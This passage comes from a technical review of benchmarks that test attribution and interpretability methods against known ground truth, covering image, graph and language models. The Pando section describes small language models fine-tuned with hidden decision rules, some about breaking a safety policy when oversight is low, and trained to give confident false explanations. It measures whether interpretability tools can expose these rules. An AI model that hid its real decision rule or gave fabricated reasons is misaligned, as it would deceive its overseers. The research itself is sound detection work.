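If the researcher assigns labels by coin flip, a model that ignores the planted feature has about a $10^{-44}$ chance of reaching 95% accuracy on 200 test images. If the researcher instead keeps 90% of the original labels, that chance rises to almost 1%. High accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the model uses the planted feature when the original features still help predict the labels.

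The last step is to mark where a correct explanation can point. For each possible manipulation, the researcher lists the pixels it changes, and the union of these lists is the joint effective region. In the example with two watermarks it includes both edges of every image, so a map gets credit for highlighting an empty edge. If the watermark's position varies, the region includes everywhere it could have been. The score is the share of total attribution that falls inside the region,

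$$\mathrm{Attr\%} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{region}} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. With coin-flip labels and a nearly perfect network, it should be close to 100%.

The test can only catch mistakes outside the region. A network may use only a few of the pixels inside it, and a map that highlights the wrong ones would still get a perfect score. The coin-flip version is also unusually simple, because the network has nothing to learn except the planted mark. A real cancer detector that has picked up a shortcut probably uses some medical signs as well.

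### Five artefacts in bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues tried this on photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse, such as two kinds of tern. They collected 1,200 photographs per species and planted one of five artefacts that could plausibly get into a dataset by accident. These were blurring around the edges, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of noisy pixels, and a watermark like the file names that cameras produce. They trained 100 networks with randomly assigned labels, and 70% exceeded 95% accuracy. Because the labels were random, those networks must have learned to detect the artefact, so Zhou and colleagues used them to test five attribution methods.

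A version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from gradients did best. On average it put 69% of its attribution in the joint region, which covered 40% of the image. Random scores would put 40% there, so it was about halfway between random and perfect. Its performance depended heavily on the type of artefact.

The methods were often better at detecting a watermark than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks detect watermarks and predict the other class by default when they detect none. LIME is further limited because it can hide a watermark by switching off part of the image but cannot easily add one. Someone who looked only at maps for the unmarked class could therefore misunderstand why the network predicted it.

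They also followed the networks through training. As accuracy rises, a network must be relying more on the artefact, so the share of attribution in the artefact's region should rise too. It rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. In a separate experiment, they varied each artefact's visibility, for example by changing the size of the watermark's text. SHAP gave larger watermarks more attribution, but no other combination of method and artefact showed a consistent trend. SHAP's success here is limited because people most need help with artefacts that are hard to see.

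Coin-flip labels are an extreme case, so they also trained 120 networks with $r$ between 0.5 and 1. Once the birds themselves help to predict the label, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the bird and the artefact. Zhou and colleagues used the Shapley value as a yardstick. The network's accuracy is $p$ with the artefact region alone, at most $r$ with the rest of the image alone, and 0.5 with neither. The region's share of the credit is then at least

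$$\frac{2p - r - 0.5}{2p - 1},$$

which becomes $1.5 - r$ for a perfect network. The artefact should get all the credit when the labels are coin flips and at least half when they are unchanged. With watermarks, SHAP's share for the artefact fell clearly as $r$ rose, and the plain gradient stayed within the expected range for the marked class. With other artefacts there was no such trend, even for SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

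Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it to look for unknown shortcuts. The developer trains networks that are guaranteed to use a known feature, then checks that the method highlights it.

### Planting words in reviews

The same procedure works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews. They then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative, so these words were the only way to predict the label.

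They first tested attention, a component that gives each word a weight before the network combines the words into a prediction. People often read these weights as a measure of importance. The network exceeded 97% accuracy, and the articles were the only words that mattered, yet they received 8.6% of the attention while making up 7.9% of the words. A reader who trusted the weights would have missed them. The articles may have received so little attention because an earlier layer had already mixed information from neighbouring words, which would let the network identify an article by attending to the word next to it.

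In a harder version, the articles in one half of the review matched the label, while those in the other half were all the same word, chosen at random. Attention patterns differed greatly across eleven training runs, though every network exceeded 97% accuracy. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, and the uninformative articles in the first half received about as much.

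Rationale models did better. They first select some words from a review and then classify it using only those words, so an unselected word cannot directly affect the classification. Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds. With a single type of article, both selected the right words almost perfectly, except that one tended to pick the first few words of the review when allowed very few. When some articles were useless, both still selected articles almost exclusively, but the model trained by reinforcement learning often included useless articles and left out informative ones. Because the classifier receives only the selected words, those useless articles look like reasons for the prediction.

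### Removing parts from artificial birds

Another approach is to let the network learn whatever it likes and then measure what it uses. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *FunnyBirds*, do this with computer-generated birds. Each bird has a body and five removable parts: a beak, eyes, feet, wings and a tail. The parts come in several shapes and colours, giving 2,592 combinations, of which 50 serve as species. If $f(x)$ is the network's score for the correct species and $x \setminus S_j$ is the same image without part $j$, the importance of the part is

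$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j).$$

This deletion test removes a part of the bird, such as a wing, and shows the background behind it instead of a black square or blurred patch. The networks were also trained on birds with missing parts. According to the appendix of *FunnyBirds* (2023), the researchers removed between zero and five parts at random from half of the training images, and counted every species with all the remaining parts as a correct answer. They also confirmed that a network could do no better than chance once all five parts were gone, so the background did not reveal the species.

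Redundancy is still a problem. Because the 50 species are a small random sample of the possible combinations, four parts are usually enough to identify a bird. If the tail is removed, the chance that another species shares the other four parts is only about one in seven. Removing the tail may therefore lower the network's score even though the remaining parts still identify the species. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that measuring one part at a time assumes the network processes each part separately, which may not be true. They put "ground truth" in quotation marks for this reason, and some of their other measures accept any set of parts that identifies the species.

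They tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. To measure correctness, they ranked the parts by attribution and by $g_j$, then rescaled the correlation between the two rankings so that 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The methods generally did worst on correctness. RISE, which hides random areas of the image and records the effect on the output, scored highest at 0.79. Integrated gradients scored between 0.59 and 0.67 on three standard networks, and gradient times input scored between 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than a random ranking.

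A separate measure penalises methods for highlighting irrelevant parts or background objects, defined as those whose removal lowers the network's score by less than 5%. Gradient times input scored 0.94 out of 1 on VGG16, but 0.54 on ResNet-50 and 0.43 on a vision transformer. The transformer score means that the method marked 57% of the irrelevant items as important, on average. Good results on one network are therefore weak evidence of how often the same method will produce false positives on another.

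The scores also depend on how the researchers convert each explanation into scores for the parts. ProtoPNet, a network whose explanations compare patches of an image with learned examples, originally got 0.24 for correctness, much worse than a random ranking. Hesse and colleagues attributed its poor results partly to explanations that pointed to the wrong places. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, then found an error in the published code. The score rose to 0.75 when they corrected the error, and to 0.83 when they also replaced the rectangular boxes around the matching patches with the more precise maps used to draw them. Three of the four completeness scores fell, because the boxes had often covered most of the bird and so had included the important parts by default.

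Researchers still use the benchmark. In November 2026, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) used it to evaluate a new attribution method.

### Silhouettes, time series and tables

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to three other kinds of data. For binary images, they turned the birds into white silhouettes on black and dropped three species that had differed only in colour. For time series, they recorded the distance from a central point to successive points along each silhouette's outline, which gives a sequence of up to 1,251 numbers. Removing a wing from the original bird changes this sequence. They kept the central point fixed so that the distances would stay comparable. However, removing a wing also changes the length of the outline, which could shift the later numbers.

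The tables have three features, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is positive if

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6.$$

A feature in a table can't be removed the way a wing can, so they lowered it by one step and measured the change in the network's output. The modified input is always valid.

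They trained one classifier for each kind of data. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.89 for silhouettes, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for tables. They argue that the low score for time series doesn't matter, because the ground truth is how the classifier itself responds to each change, and even a bad classifier has a definite response. Zhou and colleagues' method, by contrast, gives no ground truth until the network exceeds the accuracy ceiling.

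The table below shows how much the attributions overlapped with the measured importance, where 1 is a perfect match. A dash means the method wasn't tested on that kind of data.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| SHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |

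Every method did badly on silhouettes. LIME and SHAP did distinguish important pixels from randomly chosen ones well, scoring 0.93 and 0.85 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. But both methods started by dividing the image into segments, which separated the bird from the background, so they could find the bird without identifying which of its parts mattered.

The SHAP result for time series may be due to how the researchers ran SHAP. They treated each of the 1,251 numbers as a separate feature, although neighbouring numbers are closely related, and they used a small set of reference examples to keep the computation manageable. They mention both as possible causes.

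The benchmark defines importance in a way that virtually guaranteed the gradient's near-perfect score on tables. A feature's importance is the change in output when the feature falls by 0.01, and for such a small step this is almost exactly 0.01 times the gradient. The researchers set up integrated gradients and SHAP to compare each feature with zero instead of with a value 0.01 lower. These two methods may have scored lower only because they measured the effect of a larger change.

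## Building networks whose decision rule is known

When an attribution method scores poorly on a trained network, either the method or the network may be at fault. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this the blame problem. Planting a feature in the training data doesn't resolve this, because the network may not use the feature.

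In an extreme example, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023, *AttributionLab*) trained a network on just two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, even when only the edge objects remained. With only the central objects, it did no better than guessing, so it had not learned to use them.

Larger benchmarks have the same weakness. In a standard test for graph neural networks, the planted answer is a group of nodes shaped like a house, a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) points out that the square or the triangle alone predicts the label almost as well as the whole house, so a network doesn't have to learn the full shape.

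Researchers can set a network's weights by hand rather than training it, so they know its decision rule. Dembinsky and colleagues list 12 publications that check explanations against models with known logic. These models range from linear regressions and decision trees to small neural networks with hand-set weights.

### Logic gates made from weights

A neural network can carry out logic if its designer picks suitable weights. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, built an image classifier from units that clip their output to between 0 and 1. If the inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, these sums are enough:

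| Gate | Sum before clipping |
|---|---|
| $a$ AND $b$ | $a + b - 1$ |
| $a$ OR $b$ | $a + b$ |
| NOT $a$ | $1 - a$ |

The first layer of their classifier detects small patterns of pixels, and later layers combine the results into rules such as "one of these two patterns, but not both". The researchers argue that designing a training set to teach a network exactly this rule would be harder than setting the weights, and might be impossible.

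Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad were better at identifying pixels that raised the class score than pixels that lowered it. Precision, which falls when a method highlights the wrong pixels, was 0.70 for both methods on pixels that raised the score. On pixels that lowered it, precision was 0.44 for guided backpropagation and 0.47 for SmoothGrad.

To work out the correct explanations, Brandt and colleagues also had to decide how each gate shares credit among its inputs, because knowing every weight doesn't settle this. In their scheme, an AND gate passes full credit to both inputs, while an OR gate divides it among the active inputs.

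### Fourteen networks that detect chemical motifs

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to chemistry, where researchers use graph neural networks to predict the properties of molecules. Atoms are the nodes of the graph and bonds the edges. In each layer, every atom receives messages from its neighbours and updates its own list of numbers. Matuszek and colleagues set the weights of 14 such networks so that each detects a single motif, a particular arrangement of atoms. They took the motifs from a published list of 4,860 and left out any with rings, which standard networks of this type can't reliably detect.

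The message from atom $i$ to atom $j$ is

$$m_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i^\top W_{\text{from}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j^\top W_{\text{to}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(e_{ij}^\top W_e).$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ record each atom's element and its number of hydrogens, $e_{ij}$ records the type of bond, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The multiplication works as an AND gate, because a message is zero unless the sender, the receiver and the bond all match what the weights look for. The receiving atom then adds up its messages:

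$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_{j} m_{ji}\Big).$$

A negative $b$ sets a threshold on the number of matching neighbours an atom has. If each matching neighbour sends a 1 and $b = -3$, the result is positive only when there are at least four.

For example, one network detects the formyl group, which is a carbon atom with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to one other atom. A single layer computes two features for each atom. Feature A is on if the atom is a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to an oxygen, and feature B is on if it is a carbon with one hydrogen and a single bond to another atom. The molecule contains the group if some atom has both features. Larger motifs need more layers, up to seven, which combine small fragments into bigger ones.

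Matuszek and colleagues tested the networks on molecules from PubChem, a public database. For each motif they used more than five million molecules without it, including some that closely resembled it, and no network made a mistake. The evidence that the networks never miss a motif is weaker, because PubChem supplied only 24 molecules containing the rarest one. Some networks also detect a slightly looser version of the chemists' motif, since message passing can't always distinguish whether two neighbours are different atoms. The test is still valid because the correct explanations are based on the looser version, as the model standard requires.

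### The same answer from two versions of a network

Each network comes in two versions that differ only in the readout, the last step, which turns the atoms' features into one output. Let $p_i$ be the product of atom $i$'s final features, which is positive only if all of them are on. The two readouts are

$$r_1 = \max_i\, p_i, \qquad r_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \prod_i \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - p_i)\Big).$$

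$r_1$ and $r_2$ are both positive when at least one atom has all the features, and both detected every motif without error. But $r_1$ can be any positive number, while $r_2$ was always exactly 0 or 1 on real molecules.

The correct explanation consists of every atom in every copy of the motif. Matuszek and colleagues scored each method by AUROC, which here measures how well the method's scores separate the motif atoms from the other atoms. They ran the faster methods on up to 10,000 molecules per motif and the slower ones on at most 100. The last two columns of the table show the number of motifs, out of 14, for which a method ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule.

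| Method | Mean AUROC, $r_1$ | Mean AUROC, $r_2$ | Perfect motifs, $r_1$ | Perfect motifs, $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 1 | 11 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 | 2 | 2 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0 | 0 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0 | 1 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0 | 0 |

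The last three methods are specific to graphs. SubgraphX picks out a connected group of atoms, GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction, and PGExplainer trains a second network to score the bonds.

Changing the readout from $r_1$ to $r_2$ made integrated gradients much better and the plain gradient useless. Once the motif is present, $r_2$ is flat at 1, so its gradient is zero. Integrated gradients was designed to avoid this problem. With $r_1$, the maximum passes the gradient to only one copy of the motif, so any other copies get no credit.

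Leaving out the other copies may not be a mistake, because any one copy is enough for the network, like either stamp in the earlier X-ray example. But WOMBAT counts an explanation as correct only if it names them all. The two readouts also produce different numbers, and integrated gradients explains the number rather than the yes-or-no answer. So part of the drop from 11 perfect motifs to 1 may reflect what the benchmark counts as correct.

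For molecules without the motif, no atom should stand out, so a method fails if any atom's score is a statistical outlier. Of the six methods tested this way, only PGExplainer failed, on one molecule in 140,000. This is weak evidence in their favour, because a method that scores every atom zero also passes. Several methods scored every atom zero even on molecules that contained the motif.

### How credit leaks to the wrong atoms

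With $r_2$, integrated gradients still made mistakes on three motifs. It did worst on one built around a nitrogen atom, where it misranked atoms in 15% of molecules. Matuszek and colleagues could trace the cause because they had set every weight.

The network for this motif has one feature for a nitrogen with three carbon neighbours and another for a nitrogen with four. In one molecule, the nitrogen has a fourth carbon that isn't part of the motif. Integrated gradients starts from an input of zeros and scales the whole molecule up. At a fraction $t$ of the way, each of the three factors in a message equals $t$, so the message equals $t^3$ and the four-carbon feature is

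$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4t^3 - 3).$$

This feature switches on at about $t = 0.91$. After that, a small increase in any of the four carbons strengthens it, and for part of the remaining path this also changes the output. The extra carbon therefore gets credit because of how the network responds to about 97% of an atom, which no real molecule contains. Deleting that carbon from the real molecule leaves the prediction unchanged.

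Matuszek and colleagues then built a network to make this problem worse. They chose the formyl group, for which integrated gradients with $r_2$ had been perfect on all 9,999 molecules, and used six layers instead of one. Most of the extra layers just multiply the same features by a signal from the neighbouring atoms. The signal is on for every atom that has a bond, so it never changes the answer. At intermediate points on the integration path, however, the signal varies with each neighbour, so integrated gradients assigns credit to atoms outside the motif.

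The new network gives the same output as the original for every real molecule, but integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of them. The method's mean AUROC was still 0.97, so the motif atoms usually ranked near the top. This demonstration is cleaner than the change of readout because the outputs are identical and integrated gradients credits atoms that belong to no copy of the motif.

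Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to give identical scores to any two networks that agree on every possible input. The two networks here agree on all real molecules but differ on the fractional ones in between, so integrated gradients can score them differently. Testing a network on real data, however thoroughly, can't rule out this kind of leak.

### A network that counts colours

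Zhang and colleagues built image networks by hand. The main one reports which of four colours covers the most pixels. To recognise a colour, it first has to recognise whole numbers, which it does with

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big).$$

The function $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 if the whole number $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so subtracting $I_{>5}$ from $I_{>4}$ gives a unit that responds only to 5. Three such units check a pixel's red, green and blue values, an AND gate combines them, and later layers count the matching pixels. In the correct explanation, each pixel of the winning colour gets $+1$, each pixel of a competing colour gets $-1$, and the background gets 0.

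Trained networks often behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, so Zhang and colleagues added units that imitate this. The units respond to any colour other than the background and the four, and disturb the counts at random. The background is a very dark grey with the value 20 in each colour channel, so pure black also activates the units.

The pass mark for the test was an F1 score of 0.5. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed with the true background, although the two baselines look almost the same. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often failed to distinguish those that supported the prediction from those that counted against it. LIME passed or failed depending on which software divided the image into segments.

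Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check deletion and insertion tests. They ranked eight attribution methods by the known answer and then by each test, using black as the filler. The tests included Sensitivity-N, which deletes random sets of pixels and checks whether the change in output matches their total attribution. They repeated the comparison on a second version of the network, which they describe as free of the added disturbance. The table gives the rank correlation between each test and the known answer, first as they report it and then as calculated from their printed rankings. The calculated figures do not match the reported ones.

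| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| With disturbance, reported | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Without, reported | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| With disturbance, from the rankings | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Without, from the rankings | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

In both sets of figures, all three tests agree less with the known answer when unfamiliar colours disturb the network. This supports Hooker and colleagues' objection to deletion tests, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The comparison covers only eight methods, and the two versions were graded against different answers, one with only the pixels that support the prediction and the other with all relevant pixels. According to an appendix, the second version also still responds to unexpected colours.

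### Small networks that each test one behaviour

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) based *XAI-Units* on unit tests, which software engineers use to check one part of a program at a time. Each network whose weights they set by hand takes a row of numbers and does one thing, such as adding weighted features or letting one feature cancel another. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison.

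One of these tests exposed a fault in Captum, a popular library of attribution methods. Some features in the test add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the prediction and should get no credit. When Lee and colleagues ran Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a method that passes back differences from a baseline, it gave these features a lot of credit. The researchers found that Captum applied a correction step to the final probabilities, though DeepLIFT's designers had meant it for the raw class scores. Moving the step to the raw scores reduced the error from 62.9 to 0. With a trained network, they might have suspected that the network had learned to use those features, instead of suspecting the software.

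Other results depend on how Lee and colleagues defined the correct score. The table shows the mean squared error of three methods in two tests, one where a feature cancels another and one where a feature sets the weight of another.

| Method | Cancelling, hand-set | Cancelling, trained | Weight-setting, hand-set | Weight-setting, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
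| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |

Suppose feature $x$ would add 6 to the output, but feature $c$ cancels it, so the output is 0. Lee and colleagues find the correct scores by removing $c$ first, which raises the output to 6, so $c$ gets $-6$. They then remove $x$, which lowers the output to 0, so $x$ gets $6$. If they had removed $x$ first, neither step would have changed the output and both features would have scored zero. Integrated gradients gives both features zero on the hand-set network, so it fails only because Lee and colleagues remove $c$ first. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives $3$ for $x$ and $-3$ for $c$, and gets a smaller error.

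The weight-setting test removes the features in the opposite order, and the two methods' results reverse. Integrated gradients matches the reference scores exactly, but exact Shapley values could not. Setting the weights by hand determines what the network computes, but not how to divide the credit when features act together.

Another test is meant to check whether a method can credit a feature whose value is zero, such as a heart rate of zero in a model that predicts heart disease, but its reference score defeats that purpose. The reference score is the change in output when the feature is set to zero, so a feature that is already zero always gets a score of zero. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero can never give such a feature any credit, yet it got a perfect score on the test.

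### How far the results carry over

A method can look worse on a hand-set network than on a trained one. In the cancelling test, integrated gradients had about three times as much error on the hand-set network. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because the hand-set network does the cancelling in a single place, where a unit switches off and blocks the gradient, while a trained network spreads it over many units. In the weight-setting test, the error was larger on the trained networks, but those networks had not learned the rule exactly, so some of that error may not come from the method.

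WOMBAT's results for PGExplainer have a similar explanation. This method scores a bond using only the final features of the two atoms it joins. Most of those features are zero in WOMBAT's networks, so the method cannot distinguish many relevant bonds from irrelevant ones. Its performance also changed with the network's implementation. It was perfect for every molecule on one rewritten network for the formyl group, but for only 5% of molecules on another.

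Matuszek and colleagues also hand-set a network with a more conventional design, which detects fluorine and a carbon–oxygen double bond in the same molecule. No method had a mean AUROC above 0.79, and integrated gradients fell to 0.71. One reason is that the network represents oxygen as a list of zeros, which is also the baseline for integrated gradients, so the method could not give oxygen any credit. This failure results from the designers' choice, because training would be very unlikely to produce a list of exact zeros.

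Akhavan Rahnama considers models with known logic the most reasonable basis for evaluation, but warns that a method may explain simple models well and still fail on the complex ones it was designed for. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat their test as one that a method can fail but never conclusively pass. If a method is supposed to work on any network of a certain type, a single counterexample is enough to disprove that, whereas a good result on one network leaves the others untested.

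Matuszek and colleagues are similarly cautious. They claim to show that a weakness exists and what causes it, but not how often it affects trained networks, and they advise against using WOMBAT to rank methods. Their evidence supports this limited claim. Estimating how common a weakness is requires trained networks, and what those networks learned is uncertain. DiFull, an image benchmark, reduces that uncertainty by cutting some of the network's connections so that certain parts of an image cannot affect the output, whatever the network has learned.

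## Known answers inside language models

A language model reads text and predicts the next word, or piece of a word. Even a small one has too many weights to set by hand, so a researcher who wants a model with a known answer usually has to put the answer there by training. Unlike image classifiers, language models can also answer questions about themselves, so a tool that finds a model's rule inside the network adds nothing if a user can learn the same rule by asking the model.

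Researchers have several tools for looking inside these models besides the attribution methods already described. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activity directly into scores for the next word, skipping the remaining layers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to represent a model's internal activity using a few features from a large set. Circuit tracing draws a graph of how such features influence one another and the output.

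### Models with a hidden rule

For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to follow hidden rules. Each copy reads a description with ten fields and answers yes or no. Depending on the scenario, the question is whether to buy a car, choose a film or break a safety policy. The rule is a decision tree, a series of tests such as "is oversight low?" and "is the risk above 70?". Each tree uses one to four fields, and the others have no effect on the answer. Zhong and colleagues drew a new tree for each copy and kept only copies that reached 95% accuracy on new cases.

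They also controlled how the models explain their answers. A third of the models learned only to answer, a third learned to add the true reason, and a third learned to give a confident reason based on fields that their tree never uses.

To test a tool, the researchers give an agent ten cases with the studied model's answers, plus the tool's output on those cases. The agent consists of two larger language models, GPT-5.1, which guesses the rule, and GPT-4.1, which applies the guess to 90 new cases. Accuracy is the share of those new cases where the prediction matches the studied model's answer. A second score, field F1, compares the fields in the guessed rule with those in the real tree, so it falls when the agent names an irrelevant field or omits a relevant one.

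### The equally informed agent

An agent can predict about 75% of the model's other answers from ten labelled cases alone. A tool's benefit should therefore be measured against an agent with the same cases and instructions but no tool. Zhong and colleagues also tested an agent that receives the model's own explanation, which they obtained by starting the model's reply with its answer and the word "because" and letting the model continue.

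They call the danger of skipping these comparisons the elicitation confounder, and they prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten cases, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If the best possible predictor reaches accuracy $A_0$ without the tool's output and $A_1$ with it, the gain is limited by

$$A_1 - A_0 \le \sqrt{\frac{I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}{2}}.$$

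The quantity $I$ measures how much the tool's output adds to the information the agent already has about the answer. If $I$ is zero, a perfect agent gains nothing from the tool, but real agents are imperfect and could still benefit from a tool that only restates the ten cases more clearly.

The table gives the averages in percent for models trained to give no explanation, a true explanation or a false one. RelP is a refined gradient method that uses propagation rules from LRP.

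| Agent's extra information | Accuracy: none | Accuracy: true | Accuracy: false | Field F1: none | Field F1: true | Field F1: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 64.2 |
| Model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 | 80.5 | 56.2 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 73.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 65.1 |
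| SAE features chosen by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 | 58.2 | 64.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Nothing, but searches decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 70.7 |

RelP's largest gain over the agent without a tool is 6.4 points, with truthful models, but the agent that simply asked the model did even better. When truthful explanations are missing, the two gradient methods raise accuracy by about 3 to 5 points, and the other tools give no reliable gain. The 90% confidence intervals are about 2 points either way, so the evidence is stronger for RelP than for the plain gradient.

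A further reason for caution is the simple program in the last row of the table, which uses only the ten cases, finds many decision trees that fit them and takes a majority vote. For models with false explanations, it came within 0.2 points of RelP's accuracy without looking inside the model. The program has an unfair advantage because it is built to assume that the rule is a tree, but better reasoning about the same ten cases could apparently have produced much of RelP's gain in accuracy. RelP's lead in field F1 is harder to explain this way, because its score is still 5 to 10 points higher than the program's.

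Finding the right fields doesn't always lead to good predictions. A tree that uses four fields can contain 15 separate tests, and ten cases are too few to work out all their thresholds. For these trees, when models gave no explanation, RelP's field F1 was 22.7 points higher than that of the agent without a tool, but its accuracy was only 3.6 points higher. With three labelled cases instead of ten, RelP's average lead in accuracy grew to about 10 points.

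### Why most of the tools didn't help

Zhong and colleagues looked for the reason in the tools' raw scores. In the car scenario, they converted each tool's output into one score for each of the five fields with two possible values. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores depended on the field, its value and whether the tree used it.

Whether the tree used a field accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, and the identity of the field accounted for 3%. For the plain gradient, the figures were 19% and 5%. For the logit lens, they were 2% and 47%. The logit lens scored each field by the average score of the field's name as a possible next word, so a field such as "colour" could rank high in every model, whether or not it affected the decision. Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradients follow the computation of the decision, while most of the other tools mainly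 reflect the contents of the input.

This explains the logit lens results well, but the SAE results less completely. The SAE features chosen by gradient had almost no bias towards particular fields, but also almost no relation to the rule. This may be partly due to the conversion into field scores, which counts a feature towards a field only if the feature's automatically written description mentions that field. The SAEs also came from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained before any of the 720 rules existed, so a rule learned later may not correspond to any of their features.

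An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the results. It gained 1 to 2 points of accuracy over RelP and found no new source of information, despite trying SAE features and attention weights. The models are small, the fields are labelled and the rules are short, so failure in this easy setting is discouraging. But real auditors can choose which cases to try, whereas these agents had to work with ten random ones.

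### Training a network to have a known circuit

Pando's ground truth covers only behaviour. The tree determines the model's answers, but Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the model computes them as a tree. To grade a map of the computation, researchers need to know the circuit, which is the set of components and connections that carry out the computation. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the main components are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLPs, which process each word separately.

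A program called Tracr can compile a short algorithm into a transformer with a known circuit, but most of the resulting weights are zero, unlike those of trained networks. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to have specified circuits with more realistic weights. Of the 86, 85 follow Tracr programs and one performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

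Suppose a program adds up some numbers and then checks whether the sum is even. A researcher assigns the sum to one attention head in a network. During training, the researcher runs the network on one input but replaces that head's activity with its activity on a second input, and replaces the program's sum with the second input's sum in the same way. The training procedure penalises the network if its output differs from the program's, so the head has to carry the sum.

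This still lets the other components compute part of the answer. Gupta and colleagues' stricter version also swaps the activity of components outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right output on every validation example. Without the stricter penalty, components outside the circuit often affected the output.

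The circuits also passed a check in which the researchers replaced a component's activity with its average, but failed one in which they replaced it with zero, because zeroing a component outside the circuit could change the output. One reason may be that the penalty still allows such a component to add a constant, which swapping leaves in place and zeroing removes. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the known circuits may not be entirely correct.

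The researchers used the networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those that matter, did best. EAP uses a gradient to estimate the effect of swapping each connection, and EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging several gradients, as integrated gradients does. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly. EAP's poor result may be a side effect of how the researchers built the networks. Their gradients were very small, possibly because the networks were trained to perfect accuracy.

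*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used 16 of the synthetic networks and the IOI task to test a method that needs no swaps or gradients. The method records the components' activity and uses sparse linear regression to predict the activity of later components from that of earlier ones. Its circuits were about as accurate as EAP-IG's and took much less time to compute.

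### Circuits that nobody planted

InterpBench's networks are tiny, and each does only one thing. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, also covers four ordinary language models, with up to 8 billion weights. The tasks include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Since nobody knows the true circuits of these models, MIB instead measures how well a proposed circuit works alone. It replaces the activity outside the circuit with activity from a different input and calculates

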